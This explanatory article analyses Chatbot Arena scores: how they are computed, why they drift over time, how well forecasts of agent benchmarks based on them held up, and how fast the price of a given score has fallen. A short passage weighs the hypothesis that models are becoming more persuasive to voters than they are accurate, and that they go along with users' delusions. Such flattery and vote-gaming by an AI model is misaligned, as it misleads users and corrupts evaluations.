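# Chatbot Arena scores as a measure of AI progress

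## What does an Arena score measure, and can scores from different dates be compared?

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two AI models without knowing which models wrote them. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. The site uses visitors' votes to compute one number per model, the Arena score, which many people call an Elo rating after the chess system it resembles. Arena has collected votes since April 2023 and lists models from all the large developers, so its scores are one of the few continuous records of how AI models compare. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, has used them to track how the price of a given level of quality falls, and forecasters have used them to predict how good future models will be.

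Uses like these put scores from different months on one axis. Whether the numbers can bear that depends on how Arena makes them.

### From votes to scores

A visitor types any prompt and sees two answers side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes that one answer is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explained that voters compare answers instead of grading them because nobody can hold a large crowd to one grading standard, but each voter can pick the better of two answers. When they had experts relabel a sample of the votes, the experts mostly agreed with the crowd. An Arena vote records what somebody preferred on a prompt of their own choosing. The site has no answer key, so the vote of someone who falls for a well-presented mistake counts as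 much as the vote of someone who checks the answers.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each contestant a single strength and lets the odds of any match depend only on the difference between two strengths. On Arena's scale, a model that scores d points above its opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For d = 58, the power of ten comes to about 0.72, and 1/1.72 is 58%. A lead of 170 points gives 73%, and a lead of 350 gives 88%. In August 2025 Epoch AI listed GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, at 1,461 and Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, at 1,113. That is nearly the full 350 points, and the formula still predicts that voters would side with the small model about one time in eight. (Strictly, the formula gives an expected share of points, because the fit counts a tie as half a win for each side.)

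Arena fits the scores with a logistic regression. Each battle becomes a row with +1 in the column of the left-hand model, −1 in the column of the right-hand model and zeros everywhere else. The software finds the model strengths that make the recorded outcomes most probable. A win over a strong opponent therefore raises a model's score more than a win over a weak one. Two models' scores can be compared even if they never faced each other in a battle, provided a chain of common opponents connects them.

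### The arbitrary zero

Each row has one +1 and one −1, so adding the same constant to every model's strength doesn't change any row's total or any predicted win rate. *Polyrating* (2024), a paper on rating systems for language models, calls this shift-invariance and describes it as an obstacle to comparing a model's ratings across tasks, such as coding and mathematics. It is also an obstacle to comparing scores from different dates, because votes determine only the gaps between models, and someone has to choose the overall level of the scores.

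An Arena score means little on its own, because models of very different ability can have the same score in tables from different dates. Vicuna-13B led Arena's first leaderboard, in May 2023, with 1,169 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, a far more capable model from November 2024, has the same score in Epoch AI's August 2025 table.

Arena sets the level of its scale by fixing one model's score. For its charts of scores over time, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, an analysis of votes from April to July 2025, holds Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), at 1,114 in every calculation. LMArena wrote that this makes scores comparable across periods, which is true up to a point. Fixing one score stops the scale from shifting arbitrarily, but it also makes every other score depend on how Mixtral performs. Suppose that users start to ask harder programming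 questions and that Mixtral handles them worse than most models do. Its win rates fall, but because its score is fixed, the fit raises the other models' scores instead. On a chart of scores against time, all the other models would seem to have improved.

People also make the reverse mistake of reading a falling score as a sign that a model has got worse. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a chart that updates daily from Arena's public data, presents declines between releases as signs of "hidden nerfing", in which a company quietly swaps in a cheaper or more restricted version. When its developer, mayerwin, showed the chart on a programmers' forum in 2026, several commenters replied that newer and better models take points away from older ones. This happens in chess Elo, where the winner of a game gains the points the loser gives up. It need not happen in an anchored Bradley–Terry fit. As long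 as Bradley–Terry describes the votes well, a newcomer that beats everyone gets a high score without changing the gaps among the others. One commenter pointed out that when Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived at the top of the chart in June 2025, the other models' scores did not drop. So the declines need some other explanation. The model may have degraded, but a change in the prompts, the voters, the anchor's standing or Arena's method could produce the same decline.

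### How far a frozen model's score moves

Two of Epoch AI's tables allow a direct check. Epoch AI compiled the earlier one in March 2025 for its study of prices, and the later one in August 2025 for a study of models that run on a single consumer graphics card. Four models that appear in both:

| Model | March 2025 | August 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1,285 | 1,343 | +58 |
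| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 1,256 | 1,314 | +58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,172 | 1,215 | +43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,152 | 1,225 | +73 |

All four models are fixed versions. The two Llamas are files that Meta published in 2024, and the OpenAI entries are dated releases. Yet all four scores rose, by an average of 58 points.

If every model had gained exactly 58 points, the gaps between them would be unchanged, and an analyst with both tables could subtract 58 from the August scores. The change would mislead only someone who compared a score from one table with a score from the other. For example, GPT-4o scored 1,285 in March. A new model that entered the August table at 1,343 would seem to win 58% of battles against GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's August score is also 1,343, so the two are level.

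The bigger problem is that the two Llama models' scores did not move together. In March, Llama 3.1 8B led Llama 3 8B by 20 points, a predicted win rate of 53%. By August it trailed by 10. GPT-4o's lead over Llama 3.1 8B grew from 113 points to 128, while its lead over Llama 3 8B shrank from 133 to 118. Adding a constant to every score can't correct this. Epoch AI's tables have no confidence intervals, so some of the change may be sampling noise, but other researchers have also found uneven shifts. *CHARM* (2025), a paper on correcting reward models (programs that predict which answer people will prefer), reports Arena scores for two existing models that rose by 43 and 62 points between one retrieval and the next. The correction worked about equally well with either set of scores, because it relies on pairs in which one model is much stronger than the other. More generally, I would expect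 15 or 20 points of uneven movement to have little effect on comparisons between models hundreds of points apart, but it could easily reverse the order of models with similar scores.

### What Arena changed, and when

The first scores came from online Elo, the chess method. After each battle, a model's rating moved in proportion to the difference between its actual and expected result, as Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) explained in the launch post, *Chatbot Arena*. This rule gives recent battles more weight than old ones, which suits chess players, who improve and decline, but is a poor fit for models that don't change. In December 2023 the site's operators, the research group LMSYS, replaced it with a Bradley–Terry fit to all votes at once, in which the order of battles makes no difference. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that announced the change, reported that the two methods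 gave very similar average ratings and almost the same rankings. The main gain was steadier scores and better confidence intervals. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) later gave the theoretical reason: if a model has a true strength, the Bradley–Terry score settles on it, while the online Elo score never does.

The new method assumes that models stay the same, so LMSYS began to score dated versions separately. GPT-4's March 2023 version scored 1,201, higher than the June version's 1,152. Users may have preferred the March version, but it had left the site when the June version arrived, so LMSYS also listed differences in users, prompts and opponents as possible causes. It then put the March version back online to collect new votes. After about 1,000 votes, that version was still doing well, which is some evidence against the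 idea that its high score came only from its early voters.

A larger change of definition came on 28 August 2024, when LMSYS (2024) introduced style control. Voters tend to like long answers with headings, bold type and lists, and style control estimates how much of a model's success comes from these. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, did it by adding terms to the regression. Besides the columns for the models, each battle gets four more, for the difference between the two answers in length, headers, bold elements and lists. They divide each difference by the sum for both answers, so that 20 extra tokens (word fragments) count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520. The regression then fits a coefficient for each style feature together with the models' strengths:

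probability that the left model wins = σ(strength of left − strength of right + style coefficients × style differences),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Whatever the style terms account for no longer counts towards the models' strengths.

Length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the analysis is observational and that length is correlated with quality. A worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, so the regression may remove credit for some of the improvement as well as for the padding.

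Style control later became the default, probably before July 2025, when Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) begins, because the log has no entry for the switch. According to an entry for 26 August 2025, the search leaderboard would default to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" for the time being, which implies that other leaderboards did not. Epoch AI's March table has GPT-4o mini at 1,273, above GPT-4 Turbo and only 12 points below GPT-4o, which looks like a ranking without style control. If the August table used scores with style control, the two columns measure slightly different things, and uneven shifts would be expected. The log also has no entry for a change of anchor. Changing the default while keeping the same anchor could also produce a common shift, if style control lowered Mixtral relative to most other models, but nothing Arena has published settles the cause of the 58-point difference.

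Arena certainly made other changes between the two tables. On 27 May 2025 it launched an interface that lets users continue after a vote with a new pair of models, which receive the earlier winning answer as context. About 30% of votes in LMArena's data came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini models did better when the inherited context came from another Gemini model. In July, Arena strengthened its filters against repeated prompts, which removed about 10% of votes. It also began to weight battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear, so that heavily sampled models would not dominate the fit.

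Arena has continued to change its methods. It started to exclude voters with anomalous patterns in September 2025 and rebuilt its data pipeline in January 2026, with little effect on rankings. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into battles. These chats had longer and harder prompts, but they also introduced two new biases. Voters favoured the left-hand answer, and a model had an advantage if one of its developer's models had written the earlier turns. Arena adjusted for both by adding terms to the regression, as it had done for style.

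### Different voters, different prompts

Even when the method stays the same, the users and their prompts change. English made up 77% of conversations in the data up to January 2024, but only slightly more than half in mid-2025. Hard prompts and coding had also become more common by then.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether voters' judgement changes. It analyses 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who started voting later were harsher from their first vote. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share was flat throughout 2024, after falling in the first months, for which there is little data. This is fairly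 reassuring for Arena scores, because they are based on comparisons. But the share is an average over many pairs, and Chen and colleagues note that it could hide changes in individual pairs that cancel out, which the two Llamas are a reminder can happen.

Harsher voters can also narrow the gaps between scores because of how ties are counted. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" as half a win for each side. If the stronger model in a pair wins two thirds of the decisive votes, and 64% of all votes are decisive, its expected score is 61%, which corresponds to a lead of about 75 points. If the decisive share drops to 50%, roughly the size of the change in 2024, the lead shrinks to about 58 points, even though voters' preferences between the two models haven't changed. The converted chats of 2026 should widen the gaps, since Arena uses only their decisive votes.

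Arena retires a model when, for example, a newer one in the same series replaces it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that these retirements make the rankings unreliable. As prompts shift, a retired model's old battles stop representing how it would do today, and it cannot take part in new ones. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting corrects for how often a pair of models met, but not for what users were asking at the time.

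### Reading old and new models from one snapshot

The safest practice is to take every score from a single snapshot, calculated on one date. The choice of anchor then doesn't affect comparisons, and every model has gone through the same filters and style adjustment. To chart progress, an analyst would plot each model's score in the latest snapshot, not its score at launch, against its release date. Arena publishes its leaderboards as a dataset, but the file is worth checking because it can lag behind the site. In *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti reported that the style-controlled table lacked a model that was already in the site's top ten. LMArena has also released the ranking code, so anyone can refit the published votes for a period of their choice.

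If an old model is missing from the new snapshot, the models that appear in both can be used to estimate how far scores have shifted. Epoch AI's four shared models would suggest subtracting 58 points, with an error of at least 15 points either way. Using several shared models is much better than using one, because the differences between their score changes show how uneven the shift was.

A single snapshot still pools votes from different years. The score of a model that retired in 2023 reflects the prompts and tastes of 2023, and its comparison with a 2026 model depends on a chain of intermediate opponents, with votes collected under somewhat different conditions at each step. Refitting the scores to recent votes alone would avoid this problem, but only for models that still receive votes. The scale also has no true zero in any snapshot. In the August 2025 table, GPT-5 is 118 points above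 GPT-4o, which means voters would prefer its answer about two times in three on the prompts that people bring to Arena. The gap does not measure how much more work GPT-5 can do.

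## How well have forecasts based on Arena scores turned out?

Forecasting how much work future models will be able to do from their Arena scores requires connecting those scores with results on real tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tried this in February 2025, predicting how well AI agents would do in January 2026. An agent is a language model combined with software, known as scaffolding, that lets it run commands, read the output and continue for many steps. The paper used three benchmarks, covering software engineering, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and its forecasts for all three can now be compared with actual results.

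### From release date to benchmark result

Pimpale and colleagues drew a straight line from a model's release date to its Arena score, and then an S-shaped curve from the Arena score to the benchmark result. In symbols, the usual form of such a model is:

Arena score = a + b × release date

share of tasks solved = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (Arena score − m)))

Here b is the number of points gained per year, m is the Arena score at which a model solves half the tasks, and k sets the steepness of the curve. An S-curve suits a benchmark because results must fall between 0% and 100%, so a given gain in ability changes the result most in the middle of the range.

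They wanted to predict the best agent at any given time, so they fitted the line to frontier models, meaning models that scored higher than every earlier model. For the software benchmark, they ran 17 models with their own simple scaffold and also collected the best results from public leaderboards. This gave them two forecasts, one for a model with basic scaffolding and one for a model whose developers had worked hard on the agent around it.

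Forecasting through Arena scores, rather than drawing an S-curve straight from release date to benchmark result, allowed the straight line for Arena scores to be fitted to more data. Nearly every frontier model had an Arena score, but few models had results on agent benchmarks. Training compute, another common basis for forecasts, is often secret. Pimpale and colleagues also held that Arena scores do not saturate. A benchmark stops being informative when models approach 100%, but an Arena score has no maximum.

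Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods in a backtest, which checks a method on past data that it was not fitted to. They used 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of open-weight models. Predicting Arena score from release date, and then benchmark score from Arena score, gave an error of 0.095, on a scale where a perfect benchmark result is 1. Predicting benchmark score directly from release date gave an error of 0.125. Replacing Arena score with a composite of other benchmarks gave 0.082, the lowest error of the three. The composite is a weighted combination of results that captures most of the differences between models, and it requires comparable test results for every model. The researchers chose Arena over the composite partly because the data were easier to get.

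The backtest therefore supports Arena as a convenient second best for open-weight models on the leaderboard's benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about the forecasts' subject, agents built on the leading closed models. The straight lines fit frontier models closely, with an R² (the share of variation that a line accounts for) of at least 0.91, but a straight line fits most short rising series fairly well, and frontier scores can only rise because frontier models set records by definition.

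Pimpale and colleagues also warned that a score has meaning only within the pool of rated models. They forecast a 2026 score on the assumption that the scale would stay the same, but the scale has since changed.

### The forecasts for January 2026

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from Python software projects. The agent writes a fix, and automatic tests determine whether it works. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making code run faster. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and the level that human experts reached scores 1, but higher scores are possible.

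Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives results for the end of 2025 and the median predictions from AI Digest's survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through its newsletter and social media. The best match for simple scaffolding on SWE-bench is a February 2026 run that Willison (2026) reported in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*.

| Benchmark | Forecast from Arena scores | Result | Survey median |
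|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffolding | 54% | 76.8% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, best agent | 87% | 80.9% | 88% |
| Cybench, best agent | 66% | 82% | 62% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1.1 |

(Pimpale and colleagues also forecast 55% on Cybench with simple scaffolding, but the 82% is the highest reported result, so it belongs beside the 66%.)

Three of the four forecasts were too low. The miss on SWE-bench with simple scaffolding, almost 23 percentage points, is more than twice the typical error in the backtest. Differences between scaffolds can explain only a little of it. The February run used mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, and SWE-bench warns that results from the agent's two main versions are not necessarily comparable. However, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a separate set of runs with the same agent, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.4%,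 almost the same as the 76.8% in the February run.

The RE-Bench result is less certain because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. The highest possible score ranges from 1.25 to 2.53 depending on the task, so the two missing tasks could have changed the average a good deal.

The misses can also be measured in time, by comparing the dates when results arrived with the dates forecast for them. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that an agent with simple scaffolding would reach 90% on SWE-bench in January 2028. Under an S-curve driven by a straight line, the odds of solving a task grow by a constant factor each year. Forecast odds of 54 to 46 in January 2026 and 90 to 10 two years later imply a factor of about 2.8 a year, which puts the forecast date for 76% or 77% in about January 2027. Agents with simple scaffolding reached that level around January 2026, so by this calculation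 progress was about a year ahead of the forecast. By the same calculation, Cybench results were about six months ahead and the best SWE-bench agents were about three months behind. These figures are rough because the dates for reaching 90% come from a resampling exercise whose midpoints can differ a little from the main forecast.

The gap on SWE-bench then widened. By September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% with the simple agent, at least 16 months before the method's forecast date for 90%. The forecast for the best agents was much more accurate. Its date for 90% was around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. By June 2026, Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Claude Mythos at 93.9%.

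The survey shows what a forecaster could have known at the time. Its median forecast was almost identical to the Arena forecast on SWE-bench, slightly worse on Cybench, and far better on RE-Bench. Epoch AI found that people with high RE-Bench forecasts tended to argue that reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, would be good at such tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted almost all their forecasts to models without this ability. They acknowledged this, and some of them expected their forecasts to be too low as a result.

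### Did the straight line hold?

If frontier models gained Arena points faster than the line implied, that alone could explain why the forecasts were too low. This is hard to check because two quite different lines can be drawn from the paper's data.

Online discussion of the paper has used this one:

score = 159.42 × year − 321,514.88

The year includes a fraction, so early August 2025 is 2025.6. The line fits the frontier poorly even in 2024. Pimpale and colleagues list the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1,285, while the equation gives about 1,246 for its release date. (Epoch AI's March 2025 table has the same 1,285 for the May version, for which the equation gives only 1,210.) This is probably because the equation comes from the weaker, open-weight models of the backtest. A line through the record-setters among those models rises by about 160 points a year, very close to the equation's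 slope of 159.42. A line through the stronger models the paper lists, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rises by only about 77 a year. The 160 and 77 figures are calculated from the paper's tables.

The steeper line can't describe the frontier for long. The two lines cross in about March 2025, and after that the steeper one would put open-weight models above the best models of any kind. Open-weight models were catching up from a lower level, so their gains have to slow once they get close to the leaders.

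Arena's scale shifted up by about 58 points between March and August 2025, so later scores must be adjusted before they can be compared with either line. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1,284 in the paper. In Cherry AI's *Model Rankings*, a copy of Arena's table from May 2026, it ranks just below a model with 1,374, so its score rose by up to 90 points. That is probably too much for a typical model, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the models that gained from style control. The last column below therefore subtracts 58 to 90 points from the 2026 scores. All the 2026 figures in that column, and those for the two lines, are calculations.

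| Date | Line of 159 points a year | Line of 77 points a year | Actual score | Actual score on the early-2025 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 (GPT-4o) | 1,246 | 1,292 | 1,285 | 1,285 |
| January 2026 (leader) | 1,470 | 1,400 | above 1,471 | above 1,381–1,413 |
| Late October 2026 (leader) | 1,601 | 1,463 | 1,528 | 1,438–1,470 |

The January figure of 1,471 is a lower bound because it is the score of Gemini 3 Flash, which was third on LMArena that month, behind the leader, Gemini 3 Pro. It comes from a secondary source, BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* (2026). The October figure is the score of Gemini 4 Carbon and comes from LLM Reference's page *Chatbot Arena*, which copies Arena's published data.

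The steeper line matches the leader's score in January 2026 only because the scale had moved up by about as much as the line was too high. By late October the line was 73 points too high even without correcting for scale, and on 22 November it gives 1,612, while Arena (2026) still had the leader at 1,527. The line of 77 points a year does much better: once the scores are converted back to the old scale, it is consistent with the leaders of both January and October 2026, almost two years after the paper. But the correction is uncertain by at least 30 points, so this is a loose test that could miss a moderate speed-up or slowdown.

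### Why the benchmark forecasts were too low

Without the correction for scale, the January 2026 leader would be more than 70 points above the slower line. That is nearly a year's progress, about enough to explain the whole miss on SWE-bench with simple scaffolding. With the correction, most or all of that gap disappears. If Pimpale and colleagues used something closer to the steeper line, they predicted Arena scores that were too high, which should have made their benchmark forecasts too high. So the main error is probably in the S-curve. Models with a given Arena score turned out to be much better agents than the curve predicted.

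Comparing models with similar Arena scores supports the same conclusion without depending on the scale. In the second half of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had Arena scores of 1,455 and 1,442. Using the same simple agent for both, Vals AI measured SWE-bench results of 54.4% and 69.0%. By October 2026, one pair had an even larger mismatch. In one Arena snapshot, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1,496 and Claude Opus 5 scored 1,491, with overlapping margins of error, but their SWE-bench results were 80% and 97%. Arena and Vals AI may have run the models with different reasoning settings, which could explain part of the difference. Still, no single curve from Arena score to SWE-bench result can fit pairs like these.

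Reasoning models may explain part of this. Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 14 points per year after they appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model and its 54.4% would have fitted the old forecast perfectly. Pimpale and colleagues had also pointed to reinforcement learning on agent tasks, in which a model practises long jobs and is rewarded for completing them. This would improve SWE-bench results much more than typical chat answers.

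Vals AI's breakdown by difficulty fits that explanation. On problems that take a person less than 15 minutes, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 73% and Claude Opus 5 solved 98%. On the 42 problems that take one to four hours, Gemini solved 14% and Claude solved 90%. Most of the room for improvement was in long tasks, and Arena visitors who compare two chat answers rarely see how a model would handle a long task.

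It would also explain why the forecast for simple scaffolding was so much worse than the one for the best agents. Good scaffolding made a large difference in early 2025, and the method extrapolated from this to project a gap of 33 percentage points in January 2026. The actual gap was about 4. Newer models can plan, test and correct their own work with only a command line, so elaborate scaffolding adds less and can even reduce performance. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% with the simple agent and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

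### Are models becoming more persuasive?

A commentator who applied the steeper line to models from mid-2025 found that all of them scored above it. GPT-5 scored 1,430 or 1,442, depending on the version, against a predicted 1,406. DeepSeek's R1 scored 1,418 against 1,375, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,455 against 1,384. The commentator suggested that models might be getting better at persuading voters faster than they were getting better at answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 both do badly on Spiral-Bench, which tests whether a chatbot goes along with a user's delusions. The commentator's other possible explanations were reasoning models, changes in Arena's method, and a trend that had never been a straight line.

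The mechanism is plausible because voters often can't check what they read. Developers can also aim for votes, as Meta did with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). But pleasing voters this way may depend more on tone and formatting than on making false claims convincing.

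However, the scores above the line leave little for persuasion to explain. GPT-4o was already 39 points above the line in 2024, or 75 if the score belongs to the May version. The mid-2025 models were 24 to 71 points above it, so the gap did not clearly grow. If 58 points are subtracted from each 2025 score to account for the change of scale, GPT-5 and R1 fall below the line and Gemini 2.5 Pro is only 13 points above it. Against the slower line, which describes the frontier better, the adjusted scores put GPT-5 within 15 points of the trend and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 40 points above it. Of the three, only Gemini 2.5 Pro still looks unusual, and one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

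Growing persuasiveness could still account for part of the rise in scores, because a steady increase would steepen the trend without making any one model stand out. A better test would use battles whose prompts have checkable answers, and measure whether voters choose a wrong answer more often when it comes from a newer model.

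## How fast has the price of a given Arena score fallen?

Analysts also compare Arena scores with prices to measure how quickly answers of a given quality get cheaper. In 2024 Shawn Wang, CEO of the start-up Smol.ai, popularised a chart of models' scores against their prices per token. Developers pay one rate for the tokens they send to a model (input) and usually a higher rate for the tokens it generates (output). *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, a 2024 DeepLearning.AI article, cited Wang's tracking and listed prices for several models. The newest GPT-4o, which ranked first in Arena, cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4o mini, in third place, cost $0.15 and $0.60. Llama 3.1 405B, in fifth place, cost $2.70 per million tokens of either kind.

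Someone who trusted the ranking had no reason to choose Llama from this list, because GPT-4o mini scored higher and cost far less. A model is on the price–performance frontier if no other model is both cheaper and higher-scoring. Among the models in the article, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V2 were on the frontier. DeepSeek V2 ranked only 19th but cost even less than GPT-4o mini.

### Epoch AI's method

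In March 2025 Epoch AI used this kind of data to calculate how fast prices fall. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025) covers Arena and five benchmarks, and treats each of them in the same way:

1. Give every model a single price that counts input tokens three times and output tokens once. GPT-4 cost $30 and $60, so its price is (3 × 30 + 60) / 4 = $37.50 per million tokens.
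2. Choose a threshold, such as GPT-4's score. Epoch AI took its thresholds from models that had beaten all earlier ones.
3. Go through the models by release date. Keep each one that scores at or above the threshold and costs less than every earlier model that did. A price cut counts as a new release.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the prices: log10(price) = a − b × date, with the date in years. The price then falls by a factor of 10^b each year.

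Epoch AI required at least four data points for each line. It left out reasoning models, which write many more tokens per answer and can therefore be expensive to use even when the price per token is low.

For GPT-4's Arena score, the method keeps six models:

| Release | Model | Arena score | Price | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1,186 | $37.50 | $87.40 |
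| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1,256 | $15.00 | $5.28 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,201 | $6.00 | $1.29 |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 1,206 | $0.89 | $0.76 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1,227 | $0.13 | $0.58 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 1,211 | $0.07 | $0.10 |

The price fell more than 500-fold in under 19 months, and the line falls 76-fold a year. The line fits rather badly. It starts at more than twice GPT-4's real price, because prices fell slowly at first and then very quickly in 2024. (The $0.13 is also dated too early. Google cut Gemini 1.5 Flash to about that price some time after its launch, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. This hardly changes the slope, because Epoch AI's data also has Gemma 2 9B at $0.13 in June 2024.)

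The fitted prices in Epoch AI's table give these yearly falls for the four Arena thresholds:

| Threshold | Score | First price | Last price | Time between them | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,106 | $2.00 | $0.07 | 19 months | 10-fold |
| GPT-4 | 1,186 | $37.50 | $0.07 | 19 months | 76-fold |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,256 | $15.00 | $0.13 | 11 months | 240-fold |
| GPT-4o | 1,285 | $7.50 | $0.18 | 9 months | 180-fold |

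The first two rows end with the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, so the difference between them comes from the starting prices. In March 2023 GPT-4 cost almost 19 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo and scored 80 points higher, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 61%. The price of GPT-3.5 had also just fallen tenfold, from $20 in November 2022, but the original GPT-3.5 has no Arena score in the table, so the Arena series starts after that drop.

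The two fastest rates come from less than a year of data. At GPT-4o's level, the price fell 42-fold in nine months, and the yearly rate of 180-fold is an extrapolation of that pace over another three months.

### Does the choice of measure matter?

Epoch AI's table also has GPT-4's results on GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), HumanEval (short programming problems) and MMLU (a broad test of knowledge). In the table below, the third column gives the slope of each fitted line. The last column compares GPT-4's price in March 2023 with the price of the cheapest matching model in February 2025, when the data end. Both columns are calculated from Epoch AI's prices.

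| Measure | Cheapest match for GPT-4 by February 2025 | Yearly fall, fitted line | Yearly fall, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, $0.07 | 76-fold | 27-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | Phi 4, $0.12 | 41-fold | 21-fold |
| HumanEval | Llama 3.1 8B, $0.10 | 36-fold | 23-fold |
| MMLU | Gemini 2.0 Flash, $0.18 | 16-fold | 17-fold |

By the fitted lines, the price fell almost five times as fast on Arena as on MMLU. Some of this difference is real, because a small model can write answers that people like without knowing as many facts as a large one. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B got 75% on MMLU, compared with GPT-4's 86%, but was 25 points ahead of GPT-4 on Arena. At the end of 2024, the lowest price for GPT-4's Arena score was $0.07, compared with $2.19 for its MMLU score, using Gemini 1.5 Pro.

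Most of the difference, though, comes from ending each fitted line at the last model that set a new low price. The Arena line ends in October 2024 and leaves out the next four months, when nothing cheaper appeared. When all four measures run to February 2025, the yearly falls are between 17-fold and 27-fold, a much narrower range than the fitted lines give.

The Arena figure is also weak because it depends on small differences in score. Apart from GPT-4 Turbo, the models counted as matching GPT-4 scored only 15 to 41 points above it. All four rank below GPT-4 in Arena's snapshot of 18 November 2026, where GPT-4 is 302nd, Gemini 1.5 Flash is 305th and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B is 325th. Style control may account for part of this change. With the 2026 ranking and Epoch AI's prices, the series would be GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemma 2 27B and the September 2024 version of Gemini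 1.5 Flash. Refitting the line to these six models gives a fall of roughly 32-fold a year, less than half the original figure.

Epoch AI found that the price of a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the measure and threshold, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold figure seems to be for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, where the trend line runs through four models over seven months and the price fell 63-fold in that time. The fastest trends all began after January 2024. When Epoch AI excluded earlier data, the median rose to 200-fold a year, but it warned that such rates might not last. It also noted that developers may have trained models on benchmark questions, and that lower profit margins could explain some of the fall, although it found no clear evidence of this.

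### Frontier quality on a home computer

In an August 2025 study, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 to match the world's best models. It assumed that users compress each model to about four bits per parameter, which lets Nvidia's RTX 4090 hold about 28 billion parameters and the newer RTX 5090 about 40 billion. Epoch AI then fitted one trend to the best of these small models and another to the frontier models, and averaged the gap between the two trends.

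The lag was 12.4 months on Arena, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. If Arena always overrated small models, its lag should have been the shortest.

Individual models can rank very differently on Arena and GPQA Diamond. Phi 4, a small Microsoft model from December 2024, scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored that June, but on Arena it was still behind the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Gemma 3 27B, from March 2025, did relatively better on Arena. It scored 43% on GPQA Diamond, about level with GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, but on Arena it was 20 points above the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

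Epoch AI used Arena scores with style control, which may have lengthened the lag by removing credit for attractive formatting. It also cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag could be longer than the lag measured on those benchmarks. If so, Arena's 12-month lag may be closer to what a user would notice. The small models were still catching up on Arena, gaining 125 points a year while the frontier gained 80.

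### Cheap models in 2026

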